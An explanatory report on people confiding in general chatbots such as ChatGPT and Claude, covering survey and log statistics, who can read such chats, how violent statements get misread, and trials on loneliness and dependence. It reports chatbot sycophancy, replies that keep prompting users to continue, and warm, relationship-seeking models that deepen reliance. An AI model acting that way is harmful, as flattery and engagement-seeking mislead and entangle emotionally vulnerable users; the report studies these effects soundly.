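# Confiding in general chatbots: emotional reliance and the reading of violent statements

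## What is a chatbot confidant, and who can read what it is told?

A general chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language and is meant for many tasks, such as drafting letters, explaining a tax form or writing code. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from roughly a third in 2024 (reported in The Next Web, 2026). Companion apps are a separate product, sold as a simulated friend or partner, and people use them for company from the start.

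Many users of general chatbots confide in them, sharing private feelings, conflicts or thoughts to get advice, vent or keep a record. Some of what they type is violent, such as a wish that a former partner were dead or a fantasy about hurting a manager. A friend would usually know how seriously to take this, but the company that runs the chatbot has to decide whether it is just talk or a threat, with little more than the text to go on.

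### Counsel, venting and the diary

People often start confiding in a general chatbot without planning to. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who already used one for emotional support at least once a week. The six-month study included interviews, focus groups and, for eight participants, a four-week diary. Most participants had first used chatbots for work, school assignments or planning, then gradually turned to them for relationship advice, venting and journaling, often without noticing the change.

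These uses differ in what the writer wants back. Someone who seeks counsel, as from a therapist, wants a judgement and may welcome disagreement. Someone who vents wants to be heard. One of the 21 chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) said some people want no advice, only "a place to air their feelings". A diarist may want nothing back, and one user in Florida called Claude a diary. The difference matters when the words turn violent. "I could kill him" is something to work on in counsel, a release in venting, and addressed to no one in a diary. In practice, people mix these uses within a single evening and don't say which is which.

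Cost and opening hours are a large part of why people confide in chatbots. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for their mental health, and ten of them described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. Friends are free, but several of Vecchione's participants said that friends get tired of complaints, and people did not want to become a burden. Shame is another reason. One participant felt judged by any human listener, even while knowing that the listener was not judging. Another valued "a feeling of complete lack of judgment or recourse for my honest thought", and so was assuming privacy as well as an absence of judgement.

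People can confide in a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. Almost all of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed regarded the chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, and most thought it couldn't share a feeling or care about anyone. Yet almost all reported telling it more when its replies showed an understanding of their situation, and some told it about grief and trauma. Some found it easier to open up because a chatbot is artificial and they had nobody to be embarrassed in front of, while others closed up when the replies sounded robotic. The researchers recruited only people who had perceived empathy in a chatbot, so the interviews show how such disclosure happens but not how common it is.

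Unlike a paper diary, a chatbot answers within seconds, and the answer can shape the next entry. Models tend towards sycophancy, which means sacrificing accuracy or good advice to agree with or flatter the user. Vecchione's participants called this "glazing", and many had written standing instructions against it. They also noticed that replies kept ending in new questions, and one complained that the system "won't let you have the last word". Chatbots draw on old entries too. A participant in Cao's study who had lost a parent described a chatbot that connected each new wave of grief to earlier conversations.

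Such exchanges can grow into emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for comfort or emotional regulation so heavily that it may displace other people or cause distress when it is unavailable. One man in Vecchione's study, who had been chatting for several hours at a time, noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back.

### Where one message goes

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she wishes her brother-in-law were dead. OpenAI stores the message on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. ChatGPT may also use it in later chats through two memory features. One keeps saved memories until the user deletes them. The other lets OpenAI add relevant details from past chats to new ones, and these details change over time. If she deletes the chat, a memory saved from it can remain, so OpenAI tells users to delete both. OpenAI may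 keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

Companies may also use the conversation to train their models. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared rivals' policies and found that Microsoft offered an opt-out, but found no clear way to opt out at Google or Meta. Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had explicitly agreed, until it changed its policy in September 2025.

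Software also scans what users type and upload. The clearest public evidence is on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which lists 126,597 reports that the company sent between January and June 2026 to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation. Staff could hardly have found that many cases by reading. Software also passes possible threats of violence to people. According to the privacy vendor Cape, OpenAI sends conversations in which a user seems to plan harm to others to specialised human reviewers, who alert the police if they judge the threat real by the company's own criteria. A referral is a company's decision to report a user to the police without a court order or a police request.

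Besides safety reviewers, OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Cox (2026) reported this from leaked internal documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the technology news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026. The work, known internally as Project Lily, includes training ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as human. This partly explains why the contractors see intimate material, since they have to read emotional conversations to correct flattery in them.

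The contractors do not see usernames, but they see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that this summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Before the contractors see the text, OpenAI runs it through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Confessions are hard for any such filter because the story of a family quarrel can identify the person telling it even without surnames.

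404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that strangers might read their conversations. OpenAI did not answer, but pointed to a help page after publication. OpenAI's page on consumer data does mention sending "select portions of content" to service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes", but few people would take that to mean that a stranger might read what they wrote. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine it. This may be a legal problem in Europe. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation that collects people's data must inform them, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify anyone.

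Other companies besides OpenAI also have people review chats. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who turn the setting on, after removing account identifiers, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. The practice predates today's chatbots. In 2019, Bloomberg reported that Facebook was paying contractors to transcribe users' audio chats (Fortune, 2025).

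Governments can also request user data. Under a policy in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gives it to them only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 separates the requests by type. Non-content requests, typically subpoenas, are for a name, an email address or payment details. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for text and files. Emergency requests are formal requests from law enforcement when a life may be at stake. The table also includes OpenAI's published counts for the second half of 2024 and the counts on its transparency page for the first half of 2026.

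| Requests received by OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, content requests nearly doubled, while non-content and emergency requests nearly tripled. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, 146 of the 224 non-content requests, covering 307 accounts, and one of the ten emergency requests. These figures exclude US national security requests, which the law allows the company to publish only as a range, here 0 to 249. Police who are waiting for a warrant can ask a company to preserve the data, for 90 days under a US statute that Anthropic cites.

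These numbers are tiny for a service with more than 900 million users. A contractor is much more likely than a detective to read what a user confides in ChatGPT. The counts also cover only government requests, so they leave out referrals the company made voluntarily.

Chats can also be disclosed in civil lawsuits. OpenAI (2026) accepts subpoenas from private litigants and says it will notify the user before disclosure where the law allows. The largest demand so far came from news publishers in a copyright case. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. OpenAI had objected that the chats came from people unconnected to the dispute. Because of the same litigation, OpenAI has kept some user data from April to September 2025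 in secure storage that only a small legal and security team can access.

OpenAI gives advertisers total views and clicks, but not the conversations. Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising since December 2025, and users cannot opt out. PPC Land also describes a University of California, Davis study that found three of 20 chatbot services sent readable conversation text to an outside analytics tool.

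### What users believe about privacy

Users worry about privacy but are badly informed about the details. In the Pew survey, 71% agreed that AI will make their personal data less secure. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, above the contents of their email but below text messages and phone calls.

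People know much less about who can obtain a chat. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats, and 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The company listed six basic facts about how AI firms store chats, have people review them and disclose them, and 43% of respondents had known none. Among AI users, 32% had told a chatbot something that they had withheld from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells a private chatbot service, wrote the questions itself and drew an unweighted sample from an online panel, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. By contrast, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites 2024 survey data in which private users rarely shared information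 about their health or beliefs. Habits may have changed since then, or people may not count talking about a bad day at work as sharing health information.

In interviews by Kwesi and colleagues, seven of the 21 participants believed that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covered their chats. One assumed that the form she had clicked through was equivalent to the papers a therapist has clients sign. HIPAA binds health providers and their business partners, which most chatbot companies are not, and a therapist's duty of confidentiality does not extend to a program that does a similar job. Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they typed. Some also saw little worth protecting in their chats. One man feared for his credit card number but thought no thief would be interested in his worries about his weight.

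Better information would perhaps not change what people type by much. Eleven of those 21 took no precautions, and five of the eleven thought precautions were pointless. Vecchione and colleagues found that participants who knew a lot about data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful; they needed somewhere to talk, and the risk was distant.

### A violent sentence and two ways to misread it

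The expressed intent of the message about the brother-in-law is what its words say the writer will do, which may differ from what she plans to do. Taken literally, her sentence states only a wish. If she had written "I'm going to kill him", the expressed intent would be clear, but a reviewer still wouldn't know whether she planned to do it, because people say this about relatives they have no plan to harm.

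A reader can make two kinds of error. Over-reading means treating harmless words as a real threat, which can send police to the home of someone who was venting and teach others to keep such thoughts to themselves. Under-reading means dismissing a real threat, and a person whom a warning could have protected may die as a result. With the same evidence, a company can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

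More evidence would help, but careful users leave some of it out. Ten participants in Kwesi's study disguised or withheld details when they confided. One older woman asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a character in a book. A reviewer who read a violent passage framed this way would have to work out whether the user was writing a novel, keeping a diary or describing a plan.

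## How many people confide in general chatbots?

Published estimates range from about 2% to more than 50%, mostly because researchers count different things. Those with access to a company's logs report the share of messages or conversations that involve confiding, which is small. Pollsters report the share of people who say they have confided in a chatbot, usually ever or in the past year, and get much higher figures.

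### What the logs contain

The main log study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that OpenAI and academic co-authors released in September 2025. The team took about 1.1 million de-identified conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used language models to sort the messages by topic. Nobody on the team saw what users had written, according to a Harvard summary. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages and games or role-play for 0.4%, as United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports.

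The economist David Deming, a co-author, used the 1.9% figure to dispute a Harvard Business Review article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. He points out in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that the ranking came from online forums such as Reddit and Quora. People probably post about emotional support from a chatbot more often than about help with a spreadsheet.

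The results for Claude are similar. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used an automated tool to find "affective" conversations among about 4.5 million from thirteen days in April 2025. These were personal exchanges in which an adult user wanted interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. They made up 2.9% of the total, or 131,484 conversations. Most were about interpersonal advice and coaching, while companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

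The definition leaves out some confiding. The researchers first removed anything that looked like content creation, including stories, so a user who presents her own troubles as those of a character in a book would probably not be counted. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a check on another 116,015 conversations. Of those that Claude judged emotionally significant to the user, 14% fitted none of the affective categories. Many of these were requests for medical information or for the meaning of a dream, and a frightened person might make either.

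A year later, Anthropic published a figure twice as high in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The new category includes questions about debt, job offers and diets, so the higher figure doesn't mean that confiding doubled. Relationships were the main topic in 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample. The category is also narrower in one respect, since it excludes someone who vents about a sister without asking for advice.

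### What people tell pollsters

The Pew survey that found that 49% of American adults use chatbots also included a list of personal uses, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A week later, KFF, a health policy research group, polled 1,343 adults and asked specifically about mental health (KFF, 2026). George Mason University surveyed 507 adults in December 2025, according to OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*.

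Two other national surveys covered young people. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Use of chatbots or AI tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
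| Gottfried and colleagues | Adults | Ever, for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Adults | Ever, for companionship | 4% |
| KFF | Adults | Past year, for mental health information or advice | 16% |
| KFF | Adults | Past year, to talk through mental health concerns as with a companion | 9% |
| OPEN MINDS | Adults | To manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |
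| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13–17 | For emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | Ages 12–21 | For advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |

Wording explains much of the difference between the adult surveys. KFF's 16% includes people who only looked up the symptoms of depression. KFF's figure for people who talked through their own concerns is 9%, almost the same as Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice. The George Mason figure deserves little weight because it is higher than the share of adults who used a chatbot for any purpose in Pew's survey two months later.

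Younger adults are much more likely to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 do so, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those over 64. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had turned to AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. The uninsured are younger on average, which explains some of this gap, but the gap also fits what interviewees say about the price of therapy.

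The two youth surveys differ in more than their age ranges. Pew recruited its teenagers through their parents. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026), and a teenager who has kept this secret may not admit it in a survey that a parent signed them up for. McBain and colleagues also asked about feelings and included Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, among their examples. Someone who had asked a chatbot for help with exam nerves could answer yes in their survey and no in Pew's.

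Use among young people seems to be growing quickly. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) compares the 19.2% with 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. The surveys were less than a year apart, because the first, of 1,058 people, took place in February and March 2025, according to Brown University School of Public Health (2025). The researchers estimate that about 8.2 million young Americans now seek such advice, nearly 43% of them at least monthly.

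Pew's figures for general chatbots are probably the best available, because the sample is large and the question is plain. Among adults who use chatbots, 20% use them for emotional support or advice. Pew found about the same rate among teenagers, since 12% of all teenagers use chatbots this way, which is roughly 19% of the 64% who use chatbots.

### How 2% of messages can come from 20% of users

ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, and the service had more than 800 million weekly users by October, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). That is about 22 messages per user per week.

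In a week, 1,000 typical users send 22,000 messages. If 1.9% are about relationships and personal reflection, that makes 418. If 200 of those users confide in ChatGPT, which is Pew's share, each needs to send only about two such messages a week to account for all 418. That could be one ten-message conversation every five weeks, after a bad day at work or a row at home, with the rest of their messages about things like recipes and cover letters.

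The same 418 messages could also come from 20 people who send about 21 each and use ChatGPT for almost nothing else. A share of messages doesn't show whether many people confide now and then or a few do so every night. The example mixes worldwide logs with an American survey, so it shows only that the two figures are compatible. The gap between them also widens over time, because people can answer yes long after they last confided. Someone who wrote about her grief once, after a funeral in 2024, can still say yes when asked whether she ever does this, though she added only a handful of messages to the logs.

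Anthropic checked whether a few heavy users accounted for its 2.9% figure and found at most 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category. This is weak evidence against heavy use if the sample was a small part of Claude's traffic, because few people would appear in it twice however often they confided. The company also cautions that heavy users may exist.

### Signs of severe distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress, both by user and by message. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users.

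| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

In every row, the share of users is several times the share of messages, as in the worked example. The first row understates the difference because its user figure covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

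OpenAI got these figures by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asking outside clinicians to review its definitions, and looking for matches in real traffic. The company calls the results initial estimates that may change substantially. It accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, so some of the 1.2 million people in the first row were not planning suicide, and the system will have missed others who were. OpenAI doesn't give a rate for either kind of error. One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total number of people.

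The figure in the third row comes closest to a count of emotional reliance. OpenAI's guide distinguishes healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The count doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment or lonely people were already prone to it.

Weekly figures also don't measure how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and more than 60 million if they were different people each week. The actual total must be somewhere between the two, and OpenAI has published nothing that narrows the range.

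OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) contains no new estimates of distress. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then, so if the October shares still held, the first and third rows would each come to about 1.35 million people. That assumption is very uncertain, because OpenAI had been changing both the model and its measurement methods, and had warned that later figures might not be comparable.

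### What people say and why they trust the reply

Most of what people confide is fairly ordinary. In Anthropic's 2025 study, users wanted help with changing careers, a romantic relationship or a difficult colleague, and some wrote about anxiety or chronic symptoms. Those who came for companionship often described persistent loneliness or existential dread. Conversations that began as coaching or counselling sometimes turned into companionship. In the longest conversations, with 50 or more messages from the user, some people worked through psychological trauma.

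In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked people why they believe chatbots' answers, which logs don't record. They recruited adults who used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in a form after each such conversation, describing how they had felt before, during and after it and what had affected their trust. They could also upload the chat. The researchers then interviewed them for 25 to 75 minutes. Of 178 people who expressed interest, 61 were eligible and 24 finished, most of them young city-dwellers in the UK. They produced 92 diary entries and 75 transcripts.

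The entries are mostly about everyday problems, such as exam nerves, procrastination and conflict with other people. One participant tried a suggested way of talking to a partner and reported that things improved. Another wrote that "there was just a lot on my heart" and that typing it out had helped. Twenty-two of the 24 participants described feeling better during or after a conversation, but the study required weekly use, and people who had felt worse would have had less reason to keep that up.

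All 24 participants valued the convenience and said the replies were useful and fitted their own situation. Seventeen felt safer from judgement or gossip than they would with a person. One participant, Jacqui (the names are pseudonyms), thought a chatbot was unlikely to "spill information to someone without my permission". Only six raised concerns about what companies do with their data, which looks like misplaced confidence given how many contractors read ChatGPT conversations.

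Trust usually grew in stages. Nine participants started with other tasks and drifted into personal subjects, and eleven came to trust the replies more after checking them, for example against what a doctor had told them. Seventeen learned to steer the chatbot by correcting it, adding background or rewriting their standing instructions. "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond," wrote a participant called Leigh. Twenty-one stressed that they controlled the conversation, and many said they judged each answer for themselves.

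This is more careful than blind faith, but a person who adjusts the replies until they feel right can no longer treat that feeling as a sign that the advice is sound. Volpato and colleagues found that the chatbots' language was consistently personal, positive and persuasive, which seemed to build trust and make it easier to forget that a machine was producing it. Half of the participants were worried about sycophancy, dependence or isolation.

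Thirteen had also faced stigma or conflict over their use. Leigh said it would be embarrassing if other people saw the conversations. Such shame gives people a reason to under-report confiding in surveys, so Pew's 10% may be somewhat low.

One participant described a traumatic childhood experience to a chatbot, and OpenAI's content policy system flagged the message. This was a minor over-reading, and it made the exchange awkward at a bad moment for the user. The study can't show how common this is. It also excluded anyone taking mental health medication, so it provides little evidence about people who are seriously ill, some of whom are presumably counted in OpenAI's table.

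### What the figures leave out

Neither of Anthropic's studies shows how often the same person confides. The company acknowledges that the 2025 study did not follow users over time or analyze the data by user. The 2026 study kept only one conversation per user. The log studies cover ChatGPT, used by 44% of American adults according to Pew, and Claude, used by 6%. The results may not carry over to Gemini (24%) or Meta AI (14%).

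The largest gap is that none of the log studies measures how often users voice violent thoughts about other people. OpenAI's three categories of distress don't include such thoughts, and neither do Anthropic's six types of affective conversation. A message like "I could kill him", typed after a quarrel, would most likely be classed as interpersonal advice or counselling, along with questions about how to apologise. The surveys don't measure this either. McBain and colleagues asked about anger in the same question as sadness, nervousness and stress, so their result can't separate angry users from nervous ones.

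If even one ChatGPT user in 10,000 voiced a violent thought in a given week, that would be 90,000 people. No published evidence shows whether the real rate is a tenth of that rate or a hundred times as high.

Companies could count such messages with the tools they already use for research, but the result would depend heavily on how they worded the question. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR submit questions for Claude to answer about samples of users' conversations. The researchers received only totals and summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions used to produce them favour clear descriptions of harm. It also warns that a model told to name a problem in every conversation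 will find one even in ordinary conversations unless it can answer that there is none.

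## Does confiding in a chatbot help people or make them dependent?

Talking to a chatbot about feelings often improves people's mood for a while, but trials of up to four weeks have found little lasting benefit. Most participants did not become dependent. Signs of dependence appear mostly in a small group of heavy users, and researchers don't yet know how much of this dependence the chatbot causes.

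Lonely people have more reason to confide in a chatbot. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have isolated them, or they may have turned to it because they were already alone. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike and a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. However, a trial can only measure the effect of what the researchers randomised, and few researchers have randomised whether people use a chatbot at all.

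### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known trial, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. For 28 days, 981 adults used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, or speak to a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice.

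Participants were also randomly assigned to one of three kinds of conversation. Some received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as a question about how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own topics. Combining the three versions with the three kinds of conversation gave nine groups of about 109 people.

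Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5. Dependence meant feeling distressed when separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. A third scale measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life. The table gives the regression coefficients at the end of the trial, with negative values indicating improvement.

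| Comparison | Randomised? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal rather than open-ended topics | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day with the chatbot | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These are small effects. People who typed did slightly worse than people who spoke, and those with personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Even the randomised rows need some caution. The researchers adjusted for how long people talked, but that depended partly on the version of ChatGPT they used. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day by text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for this difference can therefore undo some of the balance that randomisation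 created. More than 60% of the 2,539 people recruited also never finished, and those who disliked the experience may have been the most likely to leave.

The last row matters most for emotional reliance, but it shows only a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk, and those who talked longest were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. The analysis controls for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest explanation, that people who were already lonelier talked more. But someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and end the month lonelier.

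By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. These changes can't be attributed to ChatGPT because the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both. Participants also used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so nobody in the trial was like the man in Vecchione's interviews who chatted for several hours at a time.

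### A small group of heavy users

The same project also examined ordinary ChatGPT use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and requests for support. The researchers focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode because they expected speech to encourage emotional use.

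Even among roughly 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never showed any given sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations, so a few people accounted for much of the emotional talk in this group. Over the following weeks, the signs stayed level or became rarer for most of the heavy users but became more frequent for a small number.

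Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Among both heavy and ordinary voice users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face. Those who did call it a friend showed more signs of emotional use in their conversations. Researchers can't tell from the logs whether ChatGPT's manner or something in these users' lives, such as a bereavement, led them to use it this way.

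### Trials that include people without a chatbot

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) tested whether a chatbot relieves loneliness among 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, each student either texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing the journal did.

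UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to return a person's empathy than Sam's, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. First-year students are surrounded by possible friends, so the result may not hold for a housebound pensioner.

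A trial of the companion app Replika points to the same conclusion. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either chatted with Replika or played word games. After 21 days, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With only 183 participants, though, the trial could have missed a small effect in either direction.

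In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took chatbots away from 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They blocked access to more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

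This is the best evidence so far that a general chatbot can make people lonelier, but it isn't evidence about confiding. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. Regular users may become lonelier because they lose those small exchanges. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, and may have made a special effort to see people or expected to feel better for it. Their emotional state and wider psychological well-being did not change measurably.

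### What emotional conversations add

Other trials randomise the subject of the conversation, which comes closer to testing the effects of confiding. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal matters, and others debated government policy. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, also adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking for some participants and colder for others.

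Emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. The effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. At the end of the month, people who had talked about their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

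A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once. People who discussed emotions for a month were no better or worse off than this group, while the policy debaters were slightly better off. This suggests that the emotional conversations neither helped nor harmed people. But people were not randomly assigned to talk once or for a month, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial.

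Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction research. About 23% of participants showed it, meaning their sadness at the end of conversations grew while their enjoyment fell. For every 23 people who discussed emotions instead of policy, one more person showed this pattern. When the model was also warm and relationship-seeking, it was one more for every 11. This is a statistical profile from one month of questionnaires, and doesn't mean that a quarter of users are addicted.

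A single conversation has less effect on well-being but can still change what people do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had received such advice reported following it, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems. Their well-being was no better than that of a control group that had chatted about hobbies. Almost 60% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so people may answer yes to this question rather easily. Because both groups used a chatbot, the trial shows only that discussing a problem with one did no more good than chatting with one about hobbies.

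None of these trials lasted more than about a month. Longer studies observe people without assigning them to groups. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a loss of connection. Both findings could be true, but a result that depends on the questionnaire is weak evidence that chatbots cause loneliness.

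### The evidence for relief

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, makes the strongest claim of benefit. Its first study found signs in user reviews that companion apps relieved loneliness, though people who gave up on the apps in disappointment may never have written reviews. Its second found that companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Timing may explain much of the apparent contradiction with the trial of first-year students. In that trial, Li tested whether daily use brings lasting benefits, while accepting that brief interactions bring immediate ones.

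Immediate relief still has some value, since it may be all a person wants when they can't sleep after a funeral. Nearly all the regular users in Volpato's diary study reported feeling better during or after a conversation. The effect may fade with repetition, though. In Kirk's trial, warmer models improved people's mood more than colder ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month.

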